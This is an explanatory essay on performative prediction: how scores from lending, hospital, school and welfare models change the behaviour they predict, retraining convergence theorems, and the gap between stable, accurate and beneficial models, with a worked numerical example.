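# Decision systems whose scores change the behaviour they are scoring

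## How can a score change the behaviour it measures?

Banks, hospitals, schools, police forces and online platforms use statistical models to score people. A bank's score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and a hospital's estimates how likely a patient is to return soon after discharge. Staff or software then act on the score, and their actions can change the behaviour it estimates. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. They began studying it around 2020, but economists and sociologists had been debating it since the 1920s.

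Three terms are needed throughout. A score is a number that a system gives a person or a place, and that someone uses to predict behaviour or to rank candidates for an allocation. The allocation is whatever the system gives, withholds or imposes on the strength of the score, such as a loan, help, a shift or a patrol. The reaction is what the scored person does or feels because of the allocation. It includes distress, protest and withdrawal as well as extra effort. Some part of what happens goes into a record, and the next score comes out of that record:

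score → allocation → reaction → record → next score

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the usual formulation of machine learning assumes the process generating the data stays the same whatever a model predicts. But a score can change that process even if the person being scored never sees it, for example when a loan officer acts on it.

### Four routes round the loop

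The allocation may change a person's circumstances. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the standard example. A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments help to cause the default. The borrower has not tried to influence the score and may know nothing about it.

People may also adapt to raise their score. When a college publishes its admission rule, one applicant may study and become better prepared, while another drills for the entrance test without becoming better prepared. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use this case to distinguish a change in the person from a change in the person's measured features. The studying is usually called improvement, and the drilling is called gaming. People sometimes want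 an unfavourable score. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview, knowing that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care.

The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The loop described here also includes cases where nobody is gaming the score, such as the borrower with the expensive loan, and where the score can stay accurate.

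Sometimes a score changes the record of a behaviour but not the behaviour itself. Suppose a bus company scores its routes for fare-dodging and sends its inspectors to the route with the worst score. They catch people only there, so that route looks worse in the next count, even if fare-dodging hasn't changed on any route. Pagan and colleagues list several systems with this structure: an employer learns about the skills only of the people it hired, a lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan, and police register crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

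Finally, an organisation may record a person's reaction to a refusal as a fault in that person. Suppose a tenant asks a housing office to fix a leak urgently, and the office puts the request at the bottom of the list because the tenant has a low reliability score. The tenant rings every day, shouts at a clerk, and eventually stops answering letters. The clerk enters "abusive" and later "fails to engage", and both entries lower the tenant's next score. Unlike the fare-dodging on the bus route, the tenant's conduct has changed, and the entries may be accurate. The office's mistake is to treat them as evidence that the tenant is unreliable. Shouting about a leak is weak evidence of whether someone pays the rent, and the tenant would not have shouted if the office had sent a plumber.

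Withdrawal can also leave no entry in the data. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Those speakers give up on the product, their speech drops out of the data, and the next version may serve them worse. The company could find this hard to notice, because the remaining users are the ones the product understands.

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision affects: who turns up to be scored, what the person is like, which features the system observes, what outcome follows, or what data the model learns from. Their scheme has no separate category for a reaction that is counted as a fault. The tenant's case would fall under observed features, alongside a credit score that rises when a borrower repays. That may be good enough for an engineer tracing signals, but not for anyone asking whether the tenant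 deserves the low score, because it groups a record of reliability with a record of having been refused. A decision can also act through several routes at once. One lending decision can make a loan harder to repay, prompt the applicant to open extra credit lines to look more creditworthy, and determine whether the lender ever sees a repayment.

### Predictions that make themselves true or false

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the best-known version of this loop in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy, in his account, starts as a false belief and prompts new behaviour that makes the belief true. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency sends its depositors to queue for their money, which ruins it within two days. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect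 its orbit. A self-fulfilling prophecy produces its own evidence, and Merton called the result a "reign of error" because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

Merton's main subject was racial discrimination, and one of his cases resembles the tenant's. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left thousands of Black workers unemployed after the First World War, and employers facing a strike were among the few who would offer them a job. The unions could then cite the strikebreaking to justify the exclusion. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton observed that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. The observation is suggestive, but it covers whole industries over decades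 in which much else changed.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives a stricter definition that makes the claim easier to test. X believes that Y has some quality and acts on that belief, and the action causes Y to have the quality. At least some of those involved must also misread the sequence, supposing that Y had the quality all along and that X merely noticed it. The test is whether Y would have turned out differently if X had believed something else. Biggs applies it to police who attack an unruly crowd indiscriminately and meet with violence in return. It is hard to say whether such a crowd was "inherently" peaceable, but one can still ask whether it would have dispersed quietly if the police had held back.

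The bus route fails Biggs's test because the definition requires Y to change, and the passengers did not change. Continuing to send inspectors there may be unfair or wasteful, but that does not make the prediction self-fulfilling. The counterfactual is also easier to test for a score than for a prejudice. Biggs doubts that changing white Americans' beliefs about Black intelligence would by itself have changed how they funded schools, since the belief may have been a rationalisation of hatred. With a score, one can at least in principle change only the number and see what the person does.

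A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" but mentioned it only in a footnote. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a traffic service predicts a clear road, and drivers switch to it and fill it up. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models. One predicts that a patient will probably die, and doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted, and a nurse follows up and prevents it. Both models forecast a bad outcome, and the difference lies in how clinicians respond. The readmission model is hard to evaluate because it will appear less accurate the better the follow-up works.

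Economists worried about self-defeating forecasts well before forecasting was automated. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting could not succeed, because any forecast published with authority would set off activity that falsified it. Grunberg and Modigliani made the problem precise in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Using market prices, they asked whether, if a private forecast would be correct, there is also a public forecast that would be correct after people heard it and responded. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

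A published forecast can change the result and still come true, provided the result responds continuously to the forecast. Let p be the published forecast, say a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(p) be the share the candidate gets once p is public. Both lie between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the result cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it. So the difference R(p) − p begins at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. At that point R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true when published. With several variables, the argument requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the idea is the same.

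The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an uncertain economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. The theorem also requires reactions to be continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the view, which it traces to Henshel in 1995, that real social reactions are seldom continuous, so the theorem rarely applies.

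That last objection is strong for scores because organisations often use cut-offs. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, cites school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed line, so students just below and just above it get quite different treatment. Perdomo also constructs a small example in which no single forecast can be right. The event's true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster can solve this by choosing at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure, which is right on average. Perdomo proves that such randomised forecasts can be found efficiently in general, without assuming continuity, as long as the predictions affect only outcomes and the outcomes stay within fixed bounds, which means Morgenstern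 was wrong on the narrow question of possibility.

### A worked example

The mechanics are easier to see with one person and a little arithmetic. All the numbers here are invented. A service helps people and wants them to comply, which might mean keeping appointments and following an agreed plan. Each person has a score between 0 and 1, the service's estimate of the probability that the person will comply, and the service gives help in proportion to it: a score of 0.6 brings 60% of the full amount. People who get less help grow distressed, protest or withdraw, and so comply less. For one particular person,

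probability of complying = 0.3 + 0.3 × help,

where help runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). After each round the service observes how often the person complied and makes that the new score. To keep things simple, suppose that it measures this perfectly.

If the person's first score is 0.6, help is also 0.6, and the probability of complying is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.48. The service then lowers the score to 0.48 and cuts the help to match, which reduces the probability of complying to 0.444, and to 0.433 the round after. The score s stops changing when s = 0.3 + 0.3s, which gives s = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.429. Each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to that figure, whether the score starts above or below it. A person first scored at 0.1 would climb to 0.33, then 0.399, then 0.420, approaching the same figure. Under this rule, a bad first guess does harm for a few rounds before its effect fades.

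A different rule for giving help, with everything else unchanged, can make a person's final score depend on their first one. Under this rule, anyone with a score of 0.5 or above gets full help, and anyone below gets none. If the service first scores a person at 0.6, they get full help, their probability of complying is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and their score stays at 0.6. If it first scores the same person at 0.45, they get no help, their probability of complying falls to 0.3, and their score drops to 0.3 and stays there. An auditor who compared scores with conduct would find no error in either case, and could not tell from those figures that the person at 0.3 could have been at 0.6. Both scores are stable in the terminology of performative prediction, because new data gives the service no reason to revise them.

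A cut-off can also leave no stable score. Suppose the service, like the school counsellors, gives full help to anyone scoring below 0.5 and none to anyone else. A person who scores 0.6 gets no help, so their compliance falls to 0.3. Once their score is updated to 0.3, they get full help and their compliance rises back to 0.6. The score alternates between 0.6 and 0.3 for as long as the service keeps updating it, each time describing how the person behaved in the previous round.

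## When does repeated retraining settle down?

The service in the worked example revised one person's score from that person's own conduct. Most organisations instead fit a model to data on many people, use it for a while, and then retrain it, which means fitting it again to the data that came in meanwhile. Engineers tend to regard retraining as a chore that they must repeat because the world keeps drifting away from the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper *Performative Prediction* that founded the field, asked what happens when the model itself causes the drift. (Two of the four authors, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, later wrote the survey of the same name.)

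### The distribution map

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a person's features into a score. The distribution map D(θ) describes the data the world produces once the model with parameters θ is in use. The data include both features and outcomes, so the map covers applicants who open new credit lines to look better as well as borrowers whom a high interest rate pushes into default. The 2020 framework allows different models to produce different data, but it assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever model the organisation used before it.

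A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model θ does on a data point z. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. A model θ is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning that retraining returns the same model. Such a model is a fixed point, like the self-consistent election forecast, but it does not necessarily have the lowest error the organisation could have achieved.

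To express how strongly people react, the framework needs a distance between one set of data and another. It uses the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work, counted as the amount of earth times how far it travels, that reshapes one heap into the other. If every applicant's number of credit lines goes up by two and nothing else changes, the distance is two. The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

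distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. If nobody reacts, ε is zero.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem says that if the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, and if ε < γ/β, then exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Writing θ* for the stable model, after t rounds

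distance from θₜ to θ* ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × distance from θ₀ to θ*.

Both conditions on the loss concern its slope, meaning how fast the loss changes as the parameters change. A loss is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters, so a small shift in the data cannot change the slope sharply. It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as tightly as a parabola whose slope rises by γ per unit. A larger γ limits how far a change in slope can move the loss's lowest point, which can shift a long way when the loss is nearly flat.

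The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. Suppose they start a distance r apart. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most εr, so switching from one dataset to the other changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεr at any point. Retraining replaces each model with the one that best fits its dataset. At the best model for the first dataset, the slope is zero on that dataset and therefore at most βεr on the second. Since the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, the best model for the second dataset is at most (εβ/γ)r away. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single model.

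In the worked example, the model is one number, the score s, and the data are the record y of whether the person complied. The squared error (y − s)² has slope 2(s − y), which changes by 2 for each unit change in either y or s. So β and γ are both 2, and the condition reduces to ε < 1. Raising the score by 0.1 raises the probability of complying by 0.03, so ε is 0.3 and each round leaves 30% of the gap, as calculated earlier. The score would also settle if the person reacted more strongly, with a probability of complying of 0.05 + 0.9 × help, but closing nine-tenths of the gap would take 22 rounds instead of two.

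### When the conditions fail

Perdomo and colleagues show by counterexample that the theorem needs each of its conditions. Suppose the model is a single number θ with no upper or lower limit, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. Retraining then replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε is 0.5, the model settles at 2. If ε is 1, it rises by 1 every round and no stable model exists. If ε is 2 and the model starts at 0, it goes to 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. A stable model exists in that case, at −1, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there.

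Retraining may never settle if the loss has no curvature, even when people hardly react. In another counterexample, the loss is βyθ, a straight line in θ. The model θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. The stable model is 0, but from any other start, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. This happens because the lowest point of a sloping line is always at one end of the range, and even a tiny slope determines which end. Engineers can often avoid this by adding a penalty on large parameters, which gives the loss some curvature but makes the model fit the data slightly less closely.

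These are worst cases, and retraining can still work when the condition is broken. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank, using a credit dataset from the competition website Kaggle. The dataset covers 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The bank predicts default from ten features by logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities. After each new model, every applicant changes three of the features (use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real-estate loans) to lower their predicted risk. The size of the change is proportional to ε, and it doesn't affect whether anyone actually repays.

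Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and never settled when it was large. With the loss settings used, the theorem's limit, γ/β, was at most about 0.027, and ε = 0.01 was the only tested value below it. The simulation also included a bank that adjusts its model by one small step per round instead of refitting it fully. This method also converged when ε was small, even though none of the tested values met its stricter condition. The guarantee is therefore conservative, at least for this bank. The simulation does not show how real borrowers would behave, because it takes its people from real data but generates their reactions with a formula.

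### Cut-offs

A cut-off violates the sensitivity condition. Under the rule that gave full help to anyone scoring 0.5 or more, scores of 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002, but the resulting probabilities of complying differ by 0.3. That requires ε to be at least 150, and scores closer to the cut-off require still larger values, so no finite ε is enough. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, and this rule had two stable scores, 0.6 and 0.3. The opposite rule, which gave help only below the cut-off, had none. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler version of this second case, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

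*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools, where the chance of graduating changes abruptly at the cut-off. It also reports a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even when the map has no jumps.

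Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the organisation choose at random among the models it has already produced. If it retrains on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch, the sequence that used to alternate becomes 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and approaches ½. An organisation that draws a model at random from a long list of this kind has almost no reason to retrain, because no single replacement would do noticeably better on the data that the whole list produces.

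The proof relies on regret, which is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Several standard training methods keep the average regret close to zero in the long run, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. People reacting to a score can't cause more regret than such an opponent could, so the theorem needs no assumption about how they react. It also covers populations with memory and several organisations at once.

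For the person whose score swung between 0.6 and 0.3, retraining on all past rounds would hold the score near 0.5. To average 0.5, compliance must be 0.6 in two rounds out of three and 0.3 in the other. The person would therefore get full help intermittently, about two-thirds of the time, even though the service would see a steady score. Under the rule with two stable scores, the theorem does not determine which one the person ends up with.

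### Memory, delay and competition

The assumption that each round's data depend only on the current model is doubtful for people who have been refused something, since distress may outlast the decision that caused it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data depend on the previous round's data as well. It proves that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits both influences. For squared error, this condition requires ε to be below ½, compared with 1 when the data depend only on the model.

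Suppose, in the worked example, that the probability of complying is 0.2 + 0.3 × last round's compliance + 0.3 × help. The service bases its help on last round's compliance, so the two effects add up, and each round leaves 60% of the gap instead of 30%. Brown and colleagues show that the tighter condition is necessary by constructing a case that settles without memory for any ε below 1 but fails to settle with memory once ε passes ½. When memory is strong enough, the data can swing back and forth even if the organisation never changes its model.

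People may also hear about a new model at different times. Brown and colleagues divide the population into groups, the first reacting to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Retraining still converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β, though the upper bound on the number of rounds is roughly k times larger with k groups. They extended the credit simulation to three such groups. In one set of runs, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. Waiting to retrain until all three groups had caught up only reduced this to 2.09%. The difference then disappeared, but ten rounds may be a long time. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that loan applicants may take years to adapt to a single new model.

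Borrowers also deal with more than one lender. In work that Kehrenberg and colleagues review, Narang and colleagues give each lender its own borrowers, who react to every lender's model. If all the lenders keep retraining, they reach a unique joint equilibrium under conditions much like those for a single lender. Piliouras and Yu have the lenders share one population of borrowers and work out when retraining converges and when it becomes chaotic.

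Neural networks need a different analysis because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues, also in that survey, measure the change in a model by its predictions rather than its parameters. Two networks that give everyone the same scores then count as the same model, which is sensible because applicants react to scores and seldom know the parameters. The loss then has to be convex only in the predictions, which is much easier to satisfy, but the proof requires a distance other than the earth mover's distance. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) builds on this approach and presents cases in which retraining converges faster if it also uses data from earlier rounds.

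### Estimating the reaction from data

The basic theorem assumes that the organisation sees all the data that result from using its model, but in practice it sees only a sample. When working from samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/(2β) and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the sample size in their guarantee by about 2,000.

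Reactions cause another problem when an organisation tests a model on some people and then extends it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, imagine the German employment agency testing a model in Bavaria. The model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and job centres offer those people training courses. The courses change the Bavarian data, so a model retrained on them may fit the rest of Germany less well.

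Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error. One part of the limit rises with the share of people in the sample whose data changed. Its growth over repeated retraining depends on ε(1 + L), where L is the most that the best-fitting model can move per unit of change in the data. The proof of the convergence theorem showed that L is at most β/γ, so ε(1 + L) is at most ε(1 + β/γ), the quantity in the condition for populations with memory. If ε(1 + L) is below 1, this part of the limit stays bounded however often the agency retrains. At 1 it grows steadily with each round, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

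Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the formula with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Two weeks later, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them, about 3%. The formula then gives 95% confidence that the model's error on the population exceeds its error on the training data by at most 0.3. Changed records account for 0.29 of this and ordinary sampling error for 0.01. The limit is loose, since giving everyone a 50% chance would produce an error of 0.69 on the same scale. It also assumes that only the people in the sample react to the model. The researchers prove separate limits for when everyone reacts, and these have to allow for a worst case where people in the sample do what the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. The records also do not show that predictions caused the changes. The researchers call the exercise an illustration because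 records of past predictions are usually unavailable.

The paper argues from the theory that there is a trade-off between changing people's circumstances and learning from the data. The more job seekers the agency helps, the weaker the guarantee for the retrained model. A weaker guarantee does not show that the model's actual error would rise. The paper recommends using the original model outside the sample, since it has the tightest guarantee, and using the later rounds to estimate how many people will react.

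Very little is known about ε in real deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a real distribution map, and most experiments add an invented reaction to an existing dataset. Collecting a real map would mean deploying many models on real people and waiting for them to adapt, which could be slow, expensive or unethical. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify a population's sensitivity in practice, and advise reading their own guarantees as conditional statements.

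Even a careful trial would give only a lower bound on ε. An organisation that deployed two models and compared the resulting data could conclude that ε is at least the shift in the data divided by the size of the change in the model. It could not conclude that ε is below γ/β, because the definition of ε covers every pair of models, including those it never tried. The organisation chooses the loss, so it can increase γ by penalising large parameters more heavily, but without an upper bound on ε it cannot tell how heavy the penalty has to be.

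## Is a stable or accurate score a good one?

Once retraining stops changing a model, an organisation has no reason to change it either. But the model may still predict badly, and the people it scores may still be worse off than they need to be. An organisation could aim for a stable model (one that retraining doesn't change), an accurate model, or good outcomes for the people scored. If nobody reacted to scores, retraining would produce the most accurate model. When people do react, the stable model and the most accurate model can differ, and neither is necessarily the best for the people scored.

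Low error also needs a new definition, because each model now produces its own data. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model only has to outperform other models on the data that its own use produces. Another model might do better on the data that would appear if the organisation used that model instead. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in general, neither property implies the other.

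### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Each toss has a feature X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the bias the coin would have if the model always predicted ½, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the coin.

The stable model predicts the true probability, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimal model, it helps to split the error in two. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the average squared error is

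(p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the misfit of the forecast, and the second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest when p is ½ and zero when p is 0 or 1. Forecasters normally cannot influence the second term, but here they can reduce it by pushing the coin away from ½. For the coin, the two terms add up to ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), provided that ε is below ½. This is further from zero than the stable value, so the optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias, which adds some misfit but removes more uncertainty.

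With μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts 0.571 when X is +1 and 0.429 when X is −1, and both predictions are correct. The optimal model predicts 0.625 and 0.375, and the true probabilities move further from 0.5, to 0.5875 and 0.4125.

### The worked example again

With those numbers, the arithmetic for a toss with X = −1 is the same as for the person in the worked example, whose probability of complying was 0.3 + 0.3 × help. As long as help equals the score s, the expected squared error is 0.3 − 0.3s + 0.4s². The table compares the service's options.

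| Policy | Score | Help | Probability of complying | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help equals score, retrain until stable | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.2449 |
| Help equals score, minimise error | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.4125 | 0.2438 |
| Help equals score, give full help | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Help set separately, give full help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Help set separately, give no help | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

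A service that minimises error lowers this person's score from 0.429 to 0.375 and cuts their help to match. They comply less often, and the service's squared error falls by about 0.001. Someone whose probability of complying is 0.4 + 0.3 × help gets a higher score and more help instead. The difference in compliance between the two people grows from 14 percentage points to 17.5, only because outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are far from a half.

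Most of the damage comes from tying help to the score. Under that rule, the service can give full help only if it predicts that the person is certain to comply, which is badly wrong for someone who will comply 60% of the time. If the service decides on help separately, it can give full help and still predict 0.6. The person then does better, and the prediction has a lower error than either the stable score or the error-minimising score had under the original rule.

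Separating the two decisions is not enough if the service still decides what help to give by minimising prediction error. It would then give no help, because a person who complies 30% of the time is more predictable than one who complies 60%. The service has to choose help based on its benefit to people, and use the score to report the likely result.

Perdomo notes that the framework also accepts losses that reward an outcome instead of a correct prediction. If a service used such a loss to reward compliance and still set help equal to the score, it would score everyone at 1. Everyone would then get the most help, but the score would no longer predict anything.

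*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that maximising accuracy is never neutral, because it implies a preference about who should get accurate predictions. It proposes weighting each prediction by what accuracy is worth to the person concerned. This weighting would matter where a model has to make predictions less accurate for one person to make them more accurate for another. It would not change the score of the person in the worked example, who needs help and gains little from an accurate prediction that they are unlikely to comply.

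### How bad can a stable model be?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data, and γ measures the curvature of the loss, as in the convergence theorem.

Let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2, because of the curvature. But the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data. So the optimal model's loss must be at least γd²/2 lower on its own data than on the stable model's data. The two sets of data differ by at most εd, so the optimal model's loss can differ by at most Lεd between them. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

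In the worked example, L is 1 because changing the outcome from 0 to 1 never changes the squared error by more than 1. The bound is 0.3, and the actual distance is about 0.054.

The bound can also be too loose to be informative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any available model. The model θ produces data z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ each round, so it converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative and the risk is highest at θ = 0. Retraining therefore converges to the model with the highest loss for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The gap between that loss and the lowest achievable loss grows without limit as the allowed range of θ widens.

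Their loss is artificial, since it can fall below zero, but ordinary squared error can behave in the same way. For the person in the previous section who reacts more strongly, the probability of complying is 0.05 + 0.9 × help, and retraining brings the score to 0.5. The expected squared error at a score of s is 0.05 + 0.8s − 0.8s², which is highest at exactly 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The error is 0.05 both at a score of 0, which brings no help and 5% compliance, and at a score of 1, which brings full help and 95% compliance. A service that aimed only to minimise error would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

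Perdomo describes a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure. Almost any comparison of these forecasts with outcomes would suggest that they describe events without influencing them, but their squared error is about 0.25, and they explain none of the variation in what happens. Forecasting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and forecasting 100% would make it happen 99% of the time, so either forecast would have a squared error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must use its influence over events. But if the event is a student leaving school, it matters a great deal which of these two forecasts the school uses, even though both have the same error.

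### Learning and steering

A model can achieve a low error by fitting the world as it is or by changing the world into one that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and separate them with an identity. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement,

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + (loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)).

The first term measures how well the new model fits current data, and the bracket measures the effect of moving the data. In the worked example, replacing the stable score of 0.429 with 0.375 worsens the fit to current data by 0.0029. The drop in compliance then reduces the error by 0.0040, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

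Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) analyse steering in more detail for yes-or-no outcomes in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. They assume that the probability of the outcome changes linearly with the prediction. When a higher prediction makes the outcome more likely, minimising error pushes the probability further towards whichever result was already more likely. If the probability moves by at least half as much as the prediction, the forecast that minimises error is always 0% or 100%. Plain retraining that starts from equilibrium keeps the forecast unbiased and leaves the probability unchanged.

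The comparison reverses when outcomes move against predictions, as they do with traffic. After one round starting from equilibrium, the retrained forecast is more biased than the error-minimising one and shifts the outcome further. These results cover only the prediction of a single average, without individual features, and real reactions to predictions may not be linear.

Steering can also benefit people while misleading them. Tsoy and colleagues imagine a company forecasting how well its drug works. If the drug is effective, the company minimises its error by overstating the effect. The exaggeration may help more patients recover by strengthening the placebo response, but it also makes it harder for anyone to find the best drug on the market.

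How much an organisation can steer depends on its hold over people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this. Let z(u) be the data about person u as things stand, and z_f(u) the data about the same person if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new model. Then

performative power = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

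Suppose that the service has many clients like the person in the worked example, all at the stable score, and that z is the share of appointments each one keeps. Giving no help would lower that share by 0.129, and giving full help would raise it by 0.171. The service's performative power is therefore 0.171. Unlike ε, performative power depends on how large a change the organisation can make.

Under mild conditions on the loss, a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering people's behaviour. A firm with no performative power can do no better than fit the data it has, much as a small trader has to accept the market price. A powerful firm can also gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a video platform that rewards creators for consistency, which makes their audiences easier to predict and sell to advertisers.

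In one model where people adjust their features to get a better result from a classifier, a firm has the most power when it is a monopoly and can tailor decisions to individuals, because people will go to as much trouble as the service is worth to them. Two firms offering perfect substitutes have no power. A tenant who depends on one housing office is closer to the monopoly case. The model measures power as a distance, which has no sign, so it does not separate good influence from bad. A service that could only help people would score as high as one that could only harm them by the same amount.

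### Medical models that stay accurate and do harm

Doctors often use predictions to decide whom to treat, and a model can look more accurate after its use has made patients worse off. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and these were the patients who had been benefiting from it.

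Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without. If the hospital stops treating the second group, overall survival falls from 55% to 45%, but the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

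The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a deliberately simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now uses a cut-off to treat only one group. If that group has the better outlook and the treatment harms nobody, the AUC can't fall. This holds whether the hospital has withdrawn a useful treatment from one group or introduced it for the other, so the AUC alone doesn't show which happened. A falling AUC can also be a good sign, as with the readmission model described earlier. Successful treatment makes high-risk patients resemble everyone else, so a hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping them.

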